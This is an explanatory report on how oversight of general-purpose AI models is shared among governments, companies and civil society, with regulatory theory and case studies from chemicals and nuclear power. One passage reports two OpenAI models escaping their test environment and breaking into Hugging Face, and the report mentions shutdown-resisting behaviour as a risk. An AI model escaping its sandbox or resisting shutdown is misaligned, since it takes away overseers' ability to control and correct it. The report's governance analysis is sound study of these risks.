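# Dividing the oversight of general-purpose AI models among governments, companies and civil society

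## The duties of oversight and the ways of dividing them

General-purpose AI models are models that can do many tasks and that other firms can build into many products. Chatbots run on them, as do AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step work with little human intervention. Oversight consists of the rules, tests, reports and penalties people use to try to prevent these models from causing serious harm. Governments, the companies that build the models, and outside groups such as universities and campaigners share this work and disagree about how to divide it.

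The legal term "general-purpose AI model" comes from the EU's AI Act of 2024, which the European Commission's online guide to the law, *AI Act*, describes as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide. Under the Act, such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and can be built into many other systems. A system consists of a trained model and whatever people need to operate it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the difference between a model and a system determines who has which duties. A duty on the model falls on the company that built it (the "provider" in EU law, the "developer" in American law), while a duty on the system can fall on the organisation that deploys it, such as a bank or hospital.

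The Act adds further duties for models with systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It presumes this risk when training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), though a provider can contest the presumption. South Korea sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and also requires that a model meet a state-of-the-art test and a severity test. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be presumed to carry systemic risk in Europe but fall outside the Korean class.

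### Why these models are hard to oversee

Regulators have about a decade of practice with AI systems that do one thing, such as scoring credit applications. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) explains why that practice carries over badly to general-purpose models. The builder of a credit-scoring system trains it on past cases and checks its predictions against the known outcomes of other cases held back from training. The test has a clear target and a limited range of inputs, and a second tester can reproduce the result. The developer of a general-purpose language model hides words in a huge amount of text and trains the model to fill them in. No particular job defines success, so testers resort to questions about general abilities, and the scores are often only weakly linked to performance in real work.

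The same general-purpose model can screen job applicants, write children's stories, draft legal documents and debug code. Each use has its own dangers and its own body of law. Other firms also fine-tune the model (train it a little further for their own purposes) and build it into products. When one of these products fails, a court has great trouble separating the developer's part in the failure from the other firm's.

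Wang and colleagues conclude that rules aimed at models are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", and that regulators should mostly target uses. Schwab and colleagues focus on different risks, namely help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking, and behaviour that resists shutdown. Training creates those capabilities, every system built on the model inherits them, and no single application reveals them. The two positions overlap, because Wang and colleagues accept rules based on a model's technical properties where use-based rules are impractical, where the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and where the benefits outweigh the harms. Catastrophic misuse is the clearest candidate for such rules. The case for overseeing models rather than their uses is therefore strongest for severe risks and weak for problems such as a biased hiring tool.

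Developers also know more about their models than outsiders, who see training data, internal test results and usage logs only if the developer chooses or has to release them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese and international contributors, acknowledges that outsiders cannot easily tell from corporate statements alone whether a company has fully implemented its safeguards. Sometimes outsiders do not know that something has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had gone beyond their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article on the start of enforcement in Europe.

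Developers also replace their models within months, while a statute takes years. Schwab and colleagues note that officials wrote much of the current law and guidance between 2023 and 2026, with models in mind that were several capability steps behind those now in use. Test results become outdated too, since each describes one version of a model under one set of conditions.

### Seven duties

Two scholars of international regulation, Abbott and Snidal (2010), in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, break regulation into rule making, promotion and implementation, monitoring, adjudication, and sanctions. Their subject was labour and environmental standards for global business. For AI models it helps to cut the middle of that list finer, because the people who can run a test are often not the people anyone would trust to check it. That gives seven duties:

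1. Writing the rules: deciding which risks count, which tests a developer must run, and what result should stop a release.
2. Testing models and assessing risk: measuring what a model can do, for example by red-teaming (attacking it on purpose to find weaknesses), and judging what harm could follow.
3. Applying safeguards: training the model to refuse dangerous requests, limiting the tools an agent may use, protecting the model's files from theft, keeping a way to shut it down.
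4. Publishing and reporting evidence: telling the public or an authority what the tests found and which safeguards are in place.
5. Verifying that evidence: having someone other than the reporting company check it.
6. Gathering and investigating incidents: collecting reports of harm and near-misses, finding causes, and passing on the lessons.
7. Imposing consequences: ordering a fix, fining the company, or taking the model off the market.

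The duties depend on one another. If a developer finds that its model can help a novice attack a power grid, the finding protects nobody unless the developer adds a safeguard or tells someone with the power to require one. Such gaps are common. Schwab and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions they examined require the assessor to share the result with a named authority.

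### Self-regulation, co-regulation and direct state regulation

Any of the seven duties can rest on a promise, a law or a mixture of the two. According to *Better lawmaking Information Note 2*, the European Parliament, Council and Commission first agreed on common definitions of two of these arrangements, co-regulation and self-regulation, in their *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2003). In co-regulation, a law sets the objectives and entrusts recognised parties in the field, such as companies, trade unions or non-governmental organisations, with reaching them. The law must also set out what happens if a party does not comply or the arrangement fails. In self-regulation, such parties adopt common guidelines among themselves and for themselves. The Commission can still consider proposing a law if the parties do not follow the guidelines. Abbott and Snidal describe direct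 state regulation, the conventional kind, as state control of business through mandatory rules, monitoring and coercive enforcement.

The institutions' 2003 agreement excluded co-regulation and self-regulation where fundamental rights or important political options are at stake, and where rules must apply uniformly in all member states. The European Parliament's *Better law making. Interinstitutional agreement* (2003) records that a committee wanted Parliament to go further and refuse any measures under co-regulation unless the underlying law provided for verification and for "call-back", a way for legislators to take the matter back. The agreement's definitions are now historical. The Council of the EU's *Better law-making agreement* describes a proposal to replace the 2003 agreement, and the digital-rights network EDRi objected that the draft left out the earlier compliance check on self-regulation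 and co-regulation.

These categories still fit the AI cases well. The safety commitments that companies gave the White House in 2023 were self-regulation, even though a government had asked for them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes close to co-regulation. The AI Act sets the duties and the fines, a separate drafting process produced the detailed measures, and a provider that declines to sign must show compliance some other way, as Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains. The Act's bans, such as the one on social scoring, are direct regulation. A strict reading of the 2003 exclusion would have kept co-regulation out of much of this field, because general-purpose models plainly affect fundamental rights. The EU used something like it anyway, which makes the committee's earlier demand for verification more urgent.

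### The three parties

Governments include legislatures, regulators and courts, as well as public testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The most important companies are the developers, though firms that adapt or deploy models also have some of the relevant knowledge. Civil society is a looser category that includes non-profit groups, academics, journalists and people affected by AI, provided they are not part of the state or the companies under oversight.

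Abbott and Snidal define "NGOs" more broadly, to include every non-state actor except intergovernmental bodies and the firms and industry groups that are targets of regulation. A commercial audit firm would qualify under that definition, although it is ordinarily considered a third-party auditor and not part of civil society. A company that pays for an audit can hire a different auditor the next year.

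Non-profit evaluators pose another difficulty because they may depend on the goodwill of both companies and regulators. Schwab and colleagues report that METR and Apollo Research, which test leading models before release, do so under voluntary access arrangements with the developers. Evaluators say that access is inconsistent and that they get days when they would want weeks. METR also has a contract to help the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, assess the risk of losing control of a model.

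Money and advocacy raise the same doubt about independence. A non-profit whose donors own shares in an AI company, or want a particular law, is still part of civil society, but its readers have reason to ask who funds it. The Future Society, where one of Schwab's co-authors works, co-leads a campaign for international "red lines" on AI, and the mapping compares national laws with that campaign's demands. Some individuals also work across sectors. Solon Barocas, a co-author of the paper by Wang and colleagues, works at Microsoft Research. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge chairs the AI Act's Scientific Panel and also co-led the World Internet Conference report, to which staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei contributed. These ties don't discredit the work, but when it is called "independent", readers need to ask whom it is independent of.

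Civil society has some formal standing in Europe through an advisory role and the right to complain, but neither lets it inspect a model. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs in November 2026, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe to represent non-commercial views and another to represent commercial views. 高 adds that anyone may file a complaint with the AI Office, and that downstream firms and whistleblowers have their own channels.

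The World Internet Conference report proposes assigning responsibilities according to each party's actual control over models, access to information and capacity to respond. Governments would set requirements and coordinate emergencies, companies would test, fix and keep records, research bodies would verify and explain their conflicts of interest, and the public would report harm. This is a sensible starting guess, but the report offers little evidence that the parties carry out these duties.

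### From promises to binding law

Oversight of these models began with promises and has acquired legal force in only a few places:

- July 2023: leading AI companies gave the White House voluntary safety commitments.
- May 2024: at a summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, their policies for assessing and limiting severe risks.
- August 2024: the EU AI Act entered into force.
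- July 2025: the EU's code of practice appeared after nearly a year of drafting.
- August 2025: the Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply, a year before the Commission could enforce them.
- September 2025: California enacted Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents.
- January 2026: South Korea issued the decree that fills in its AI Framework Act, including the computing threshold.
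- 2 August 2026: the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports.
- 24 August 2026: the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

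To find out how far binding law has spread beyond these cases, Schwab and colleagues mapped nineteen states and the EU between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They call these jurisdictions "middle powers" because none hosts a developer at the frontier of capability, which excludes the United States and China. Five researchers read statutes, decrees, guidance, strategies and bills, and coded each relevant provision under four headings: systemic risk assessment, evaluation and verification, prohibitions and monitoring, and serious incident reporting. A language model proposed many of the codes, and a researcher checked each one against the source. When a completed search found nothing, the team recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

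The search found 382 provisions in 101 instruments. Only 85 (22%) are binding, and the EU (26) and Brazil (18) account for more than half of those. Schwab and colleagues count ten jurisdictions with no binding provision in force but list only nine. Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and South Africa have none at all, while in France and Germany the binding rules come directly from EU law.

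Duties on the companies that build models are even rarer. Of 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, six are binding, and only two of those, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of Korea's Framework Act, require a model's builder to test or assess it. The paper's abstract mentions only the EU, but its detailed findings include Korea. Ninety of the 136 provide for self-assessment, and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party. All binding duties on providers to report serious incidents come from EU law. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The UK's institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

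These figures cover only written law. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a country without a binding provision can still exert real pressure. The coding scheme also borrows from the AI Act, which favours the EU, and the team relied on AI-assisted translation for the Korean texts. Even so, the World Internet Conference report, a looser survey that graded 24 countries on public information up to the end of August 2026, found similar gaps. About two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for setting standards, compared with fewer than 40% for red-teaming and auditing, around a quarter for incident reporting, and a fifth for mitigating risks and controlling deployment. Governments have made more progress on writing rules than on the duties that require access to a model or reports of its failures.

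Statutes assign oversight duties, but other evidence is needed to establish who can carry them out. Theories of regulation can be used to predict this. Chemicals, nuclear power and aviation have longer histories of shared oversight, and online platforms have already been subject to several European codes. Researchers have run field experiments on auditors and scored AI companies against their promises. European and American law has begun to produce first results, and incident records are growing. For each source, the question is whether a particular party performed a particular duty, and under what conditions.

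## What theories of regulation predict about shared oversight

Most of the theory of shared oversight comes from older industries. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) drew on fieldwork in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies to argue that some mixture of state control and leaving firms alone always exists, and that the practical problem is how the state should respond to what firms do. Theories like this one start from assumptions about what firms and regulators want and know. They can identify the conditions an arrangement depends on, but only evidence can show whether AI developers and their regulators meet them.

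### The enforcement pyramid

Some firms obey the law because it is the law, others obey only when it pays, and the same manager can do both at different times. Firms that obey only when it pays will take advantage of a regulator who relies on persuasion alone. But punishing every violation insults people who meant to comply, and it takes time away from inspection, as when a mine inspector has to be in court instead of in the mines. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore advise regulators to begin with persuasion, punish if the firm cheats, and forgive once it complies again, a strategy game theorists call tit-for-tat.

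The enforcement pyramid turns that advice into an ordered set of sanctions. In the book's example, a regulator moves from persuasion to a warning letter, then a civil fine, a criminal prosecution, a temporary suspension of the firm's licence and permanent revocation. The pyramid is wide at the bottom because most cases end there, since firms know the regulator can eventually revoke their licence.

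A regulator's intermediate sanctions matter as much as the severity of its harshest one. A broadcasting regulator whose only power is to take a station off the air can rarely use it, because the public would not accept losing a station over a minor breach. Broadcasters know this, so the threat does little to deter them. An AI regulator could face the same problem, because withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses have built into their products would hurt those businesses too, and a developer might reasonably doubt that any official would do it. The EU's powers since August 2026 at least include some intermediate steps, ranging from information requests through fines to restrictions on market access.

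Evidence for the pyramid is thinner than its reputation suggests. An earlier study of 96 Australian agencies by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found a cluster that had enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or stopping production on an oil rig, but hardly ever used them. This fits the theory, but Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved their goals. An agency that never punishes anyone may be overseeing firms that comply, or may have stopped checking whether they do.

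### Tripartism

The pyramid leaves officials to decide whom to forgive, which invites capture: the regulator comes to serve the firm's interests instead of the public's. Ayres and Braithwaite analyse the problem with a game they take from the political scientist John Scholz. A factory emits sulphur. The firm can pursue the aim of the pollution rules or evade it, and the regulator can be flexible (overlooking technical breaches) or strict. Scholz's example gives these yearly results:

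| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons removed; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3 million |

Suppose the two meet only once. Whatever the other does, the firm saves $1 million by evading, and the regulator removes another 25 tons by being strict. So the firm evades, the regulator is strict, and they remove 75 tons for $3 million when they could have removed 100 tons for $2 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best move leaves both worse off.

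Repeated dealings can give the firm and the regulator a reason to cooperate. If the regulator plays tit-for-tat, evasion saves the firm $1 million in the first year and costs it an extra $1 million in every later year of strict treatment. The firm therefore does better to cooperate as long as a dollar next year is worth more than 50 cents to it today, after allowing for the chance that the two never meet again. An AI developer and its regulator could also gain from cooperating. A developer that trusted its regulator might report a weakness that no rule required it to disclose, and the regulator might waive a test that no longer measured anything useful.

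The conditions that favour cooperation also favour capture. The Australian study found that agencies were more cooperative when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors each time, and recruited those inspectors from the industry. Familiarity builds trust, but it also gives corrupt officials and corrupt firms time to find each other. The usual remedy is to rotate inspectors, but that ends the long relationships that made cooperation possible. A regulator of the most capable AI models would oversee only a handful of companies and would probably have to hire from them, so it could expect more cooperation and a higher risk of capture.

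In the model, a captured regulator counts the firm's payoff as partly its own. Write α for the weight it gives the firm, from 0 (full independence) to 1 (complete capture):

regulator's payoff = α × firm's payoff + (1 − α) × public's payoff

In a made-up example to show what α does, each side gets 4 when both cooperate and 3 when both are hostile. When one side exploits the other, the exploiter gets 5 and the victim gets 0.

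- **The firm cooperates.** An independent regulator gets 5 by cracking down anyway and 4 by staying flexible. Once α passes 0.2, cracking down is worth less than 4, so the regulator leaves the cooperative firm alone.
- **The firm cheats.** An independent regulator gets 0 by staying flexible and 3 by cracking down. Once α passes 0.6, flexibility is worth more than 3, and the regulator lets the cheating go.

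Some sympathy for the industry makes a regulator more reasonable, which Ayres and Braithwaite call "efficient capture", but too much protects companies that cheat. In a law-review article, Reiss (2012) similarly argues that scholars should stop using "capture" as an insult and study empirically when a close relationship between regulator and industry serves the public.

Tripartism is meant to keep the useful closeness and prevent the harmful kind. It brings in a public-interest group as a third player and gives it three powers:

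1. access to all the information the regulator has;
2. a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm make deals;
3. the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute.

Giving outside groups the right to sue makes capture harder, because a firm then has to win them over as well as the regulator. On the made-up scale, a firm gains 1 point by cheating a flexible regulator (5 instead of 4). If winning the regulator over takes 0.4 points of lobbying, the firm still gains by cheating. But if two groups can also sue, and each takes as much lobbying to win over, the total is 1.2 points and the firm does better to cooperate.

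Information helps the group avoid attacking firms that cooperate. In Scholz's table, strict enforcement removes more sulphur whether the firm cooperates or evades, so a group that cannot tell the two apart has good reason to be strict with every firm. A seat at the negotiating table lets the group object before the firm has spent its money, and perhaps suggest something cheaper.

Firms can capture the group as well. Ayres and Braithwaite answer this objection with "contestable guardianship", an idea they adapt from economics. A company with no competitors may still keep its prices low if newcomers could easily enter the market. Similarly, a group will guard the public interest if others could take its place, because a firm cannot bribe everyone who might step forward. Members can vote out leaders who betray them, the government can give the seat to a rival group, and outsiders can found a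 new one.

This reply depends on members and rivals being able to learn what the group agreed to, a condition that AI oversight does not meet well. Some test results describe how a model helps with a pathogen or how to get around its safeguards, and publishing them would be dangerous. If only a few vetted evaluators may see such results, nobody else can tell whether those evaluators have become too lenient. Edited summaries would help, but readers would have to trust whoever edits them.

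A group can also be too hostile. Campaigns raise money and win members through conflict, and their leaders may prefer losing a dramatic fight to accepting an unexciting settlement. Scholz found in data from 34 American states that workplace-safety enforcement was less effective where labour was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that he measured involvement by the number of complaints, which weak enforcement may itself produce. They expect groups to become more moderate once they have real influence, and cite the Australian and Swedish trade-union confederations as examples.

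Their own evidence suggests that weakness is the more common problem. In joint safety committees on American construction sites, workers and managers solved most problems quickly. In serious disputes, workers sometimes gave way to a manager who offered no reasons. Civil-society groups facing an AI developer would have even less to bargain with than construction workers, who at least see the site every day.

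*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of Ayres and Braithwaite's book, argues that they underestimate how subtly and in how many ways interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves make fairly modest claims for tripartism. They say it is not ready to be implemented without local research, and that groups can more realistically hope to become credible watchdogs than equal partners.

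### Letting firms write the rules

Ayres and Braithwaite also draw a pyramid for whole industries. At the bottom the industry regulates itself, and at the top the state writes the rules and punishes every breach automatically. Between them the book places enforced self-regulation, which works as follows:

1. Each company writes rules for its own operations.
2. A regulator approves the rules, or returns them if they are too weak or fall below a minimum set in law. Public-interest groups can comment.
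3. The company runs its own inspection team, and government inspectors check that the team is independent and tough enough.
4. If managers overrule the team, its director must tell the regulator or face criminal liability.
5. Breaking the approved rules is an offence, even though the company wrote them.

The main attraction is that companies can inspect themselves far more thoroughly than governments can inspect them. At one American drug company's Australian subsidiary, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and staff knew the date in advance. Rules written for one company can also change quickly, because the regulator need not worry about setting a precedent for others. That would be a considerable advantage with fast-changing AI models.

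AI companies' safety frameworks resemble the first step, but without approval and penalties, a framework is ordinary self-regulation. Approval is likely to be the difficult part for AI, because a regulator can send back a weak rule only if it knows the rule is weak, and the developer has most of the evidence about what its model can do.

Management-based regulation is a related approach that requires less of the state at the outset. As Coglianese and Lazer (2003) define it in *Management-Based Regulation*, the government directs firms to plan how they will meet a public goal and lets them choose the means. Coglianese and Lazer studied it in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, and compared it with two more traditional kinds of rule. Technology-based rules prescribe a method, so they suit industries where one method works for every firm. Performance-based rules prescribe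 a result, which the regulator must be able to measure. Management-based regulation makes most sense when firms differ widely and the regulator can't easily measure the harm.

AI developers clearly meet the measurement condition, at least for severe risks, since no one can measure the chance that someone will misuse a model to cause a catastrophe. They meet the other condition less clearly, because the leading developers use broadly similar methods. But those methods change so fast that a rule prescribing one of them would soon be out of date.

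This approach is weak because a good plan is hard to define. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that regulators have to step in at several stages of production, and that "good management" is ambiguous. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) find this problem in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Under the standard, a business adopts AI objectives such as fairness, assesses its impacts against them and keeps records. The technical detail is left to the business, so a developer could follow every step and still release a dangerous model.

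### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark want to hand the technical work to a new kind of organisation, the licensed private regulator. (Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.) The government would decide what outcome it wants, license private regulators that can show their methods achieve it, and require every developer to hire one. The private regulator would then set detailed requirements and monitor the developer, and could impose penalties.

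Developers can switch between private regulators, so the regulators compete on cost and efficiency. This competition is supposed to encourage them to invest in better tools, such as automated red-teaming, which Hadfield and Clark doubt governments would build. The government still makes the political decisions, such as how much risk to accept in return for innovation. Hadfield and Clark object to industry standards bodies partly because those bodies make such decisions without answering to voters.

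In their main AI example, which concerns biological weapons, a government would set a deadline for developers to hire a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would license companies whose testing "warrants high confidence" that terrorists could not use a model to help produce dangerous toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and revise the standard as they learned more.

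Developers might shop for the laxest regulator, and Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators might help their clients cheat in order to win business. They argue that the government must therefore monitor results and suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator that does this. Competitors would have a reason to expose a lax rival, and officials could concentrate on five or ten private regulators instead of perhaps a thousand companies. They add that none of this works if the government neglects its part. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the American aviation regulator's oversight was badly underfunded.

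The answer is convincing for harms that officials can count. If one private regulator's clients have twice as many self-driving car crashes as another's, the government can see the difference and act. With biological weapons, a strict regulator and a lax one might both show zero attacks for years, so the licensing experts would have to judge the tests directly. That takes technical skill, and the government's shortage of it was one reason for the scheme. Hadfield and Clark concede that governments would still need more in-house expertise.

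The small number of leading developers is a further problem for the scheme. A market with two or three developers could hardly support several competing regulators, as Hadfield and Clark acknowledge. Overseeing ten regulators is easier than overseeing a thousand companies, but that advantage disappears if there are only ten companies. Regulators could reach a larger market with licences in several countries, but this would not create more frontier developers. The scheme looks better suited to the many firms that build AI into products than to the few that train the most capable models.

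### How large a penalty has to be

All these arrangements rely on the state being able to make cheating unprofitable. In the simplest model of deterrence, a firm refrains from a breach when:

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the breach

Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of $50 billion and a 5% chance of being penalized for a breach. The EU's AI Act caps the fine for a company of this size at 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion. With the maximum fine, the expected cost of the breach is 5% of that, or $75 million. Under a law with a maximum fine of $1 million, which is closer to the scale of American state laws, the expected cost is $50,000.

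Suppose the developer could save $20 million by skipping a safety test that would delay a release. The turnover-based fine deters the developer as long as the chance of a penalty is above about 1.3%. The $1 million fine does not deter it even if a penalty is certain, because the gain is twenty times the fine. Better monitoring would therefore increase deterrence only under the first law, unless the state enforcing the second could count the breach as many separate violations.

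Stricter rules can make things worse if penalties stay the same. Ayres and Braithwaite cite work by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser showing that as a standard tightens, compliance costs more while the expected penalty stays roughly constant, so more firms choose to break the rule. Past some point, the extra breaches outweigh the better performance of the firms that still comply.

A fine is only part of what a developer stands to lose:

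- **Reputation.** Braithwaite and Brent Fisse interviewed executives at large companies that had been through public scandals. Few of the companies had suffered serious financial damage, but the executives cared deeply about their own and their company's good name.
- **Orders to withdraw a model.** A developer that earns $10 billion a year from one model would lose over $800 million in revenue for each month it was off the market. That dwarfs most fines, if the developer believes the regulator would really give the order.
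- **Lawsuits.** Damages can exceed a fine, though claimants would first have to pin the harm on the developer.

The formula also assumes that firms break rules on purpose. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, contrast two approaches, one that treats the firm as a "rational black box" that responds to penalties and one that targets its internal management. If a developer misses a danger because its safety team is disorganised, an inspector who helps reorganise the team may do more good than a larger fine.

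The 5% is the least certain number in the illustration, and theory cannot supply a better one. A penalty requires someone to notice the breach, prove it, and persuade an authority to act. If each step succeeds 37% of the time, the chance of a penalty is about 5%.

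## Case histories from chemicals, nuclear power and aviation

Three American industries offer evidence on two questions that theory can't settle: how firms behave when nobody punishes them, and how much a regulator notices when the industry knows more than the regulator does. Chemical companies wrote a safety code and graded themselves on it. Nuclear utilities inspected one another while a federal regulator also inspected them. Boeing employees approved parts of the company's aircraft on the government's behalf.

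### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster also hurt the reputation of other chemical companies, because most of the public did not distinguish one from another. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% in American polls between 1980 and 1990. The industry responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that began in Canada in 1985 and reached the United States a few years later. The main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, made participation a condition of membership.

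Companies kept almost every duty for themselves. The association wrote six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Each company chose its own targets, carried out the work, and graded its own progress in an annual report signed by the chief executive. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but gave no amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

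King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked anyway. They could do so because federal law requires larger plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public inventory. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and the comparison went as follows:

1. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
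2. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit.
3. They scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate, and averaged the scores across each company's plants.
4. They compared the yearly improvement of members (130 companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996) with that of non-members.

Members were dirtier than comparable companies in 1990 and improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for all fixed differences between firms, but that test relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, and weaker evidence that it slowed improvement down. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over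 the decade, but only the non-members' rate of improvement increased after 1990.

King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. A company with a poor record could join, change very little, and point to its membership when activists or courts challenged it. Membership worked as a "smoke screen" because it made good and bad companies look alike.

The programme applied automatically to companies that already belonged to the association, and those that joined after 1990 were no dirtier than existing members. The data therefore don't support the popular account that polluters joined for cover. It seems more likely that members made less effort once they were in the programme. They may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

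Companies choose whether to join, so members and non-members may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking at a company's other plants. Suppose local pressure on a plant in New Jersey makes a company more likely to join. That pressure shouldn't directly change emissions from the company's plant in Louisiana, so any change there can be attributed to membership. Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, or nearly four years of the industry's average progress. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and found increases of 7–9%, but only in some versions of the analysis. The size of the estimated increase depends on the method, but neither version of the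 paper found a benefit on average.

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched similar plants, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A plausible reason for the difference between accidents and routine emissions is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and stops its production, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. Members therefore had a selfish reason to use what they learned from each other about preventing explosions.

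The association announced mandatory certification in 2002, launched it in 2005, and required every member to complete an audit by an accredited outside firm by the end of 2007. King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme.

Certification had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents, though. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 member and non-member plants before and after the change and found no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents across 1,136 facilities.

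The content of the audits probably explains this. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions study, describes how auditors certify that a company has a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. They do not require any particular level of emissions. Certification also had less to add by 2002, because government rules then covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988.

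Nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo third-party audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). The council also reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, but without figures for non-members, nobody can tell whether Responsible Care contributed.

### Nuclear power: peer inspection with a regulator behind it

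Part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Before the accident, many utility executives saw a nuclear plant as just another power station and left others in the company to run it, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. A presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" as well as obeying stricter federal rules. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation with a board made up mainly of chief executives.

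In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known account of INPO, Rees describes the industry's transformation and considers INPO a surprising success. The title refers to the risk that an accident at the worst-run plant would ruin all the utilities.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept its legal duties of writing binding rules, licensing and inspecting plants, and fining violators. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal authority, but it sets standards above the legal minimum, judges plants against them, and passes on lessons from one plant to the rest.

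The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies and described its inspections as of about 2010. INPO visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that inspection only. Each inspection took five to six weeks, including two at the plant. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it avoided the shortage of expertise common among government inspectors.

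INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the heads of all 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting, and a 5 triggered a shutdown. At the dinner for the wider conference, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

Poor grades cost utilities money as well as embarrassing them, because their mutual insurer could see the grades and charged lower premiums for well-rated sites. No utility had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have lost its cover.

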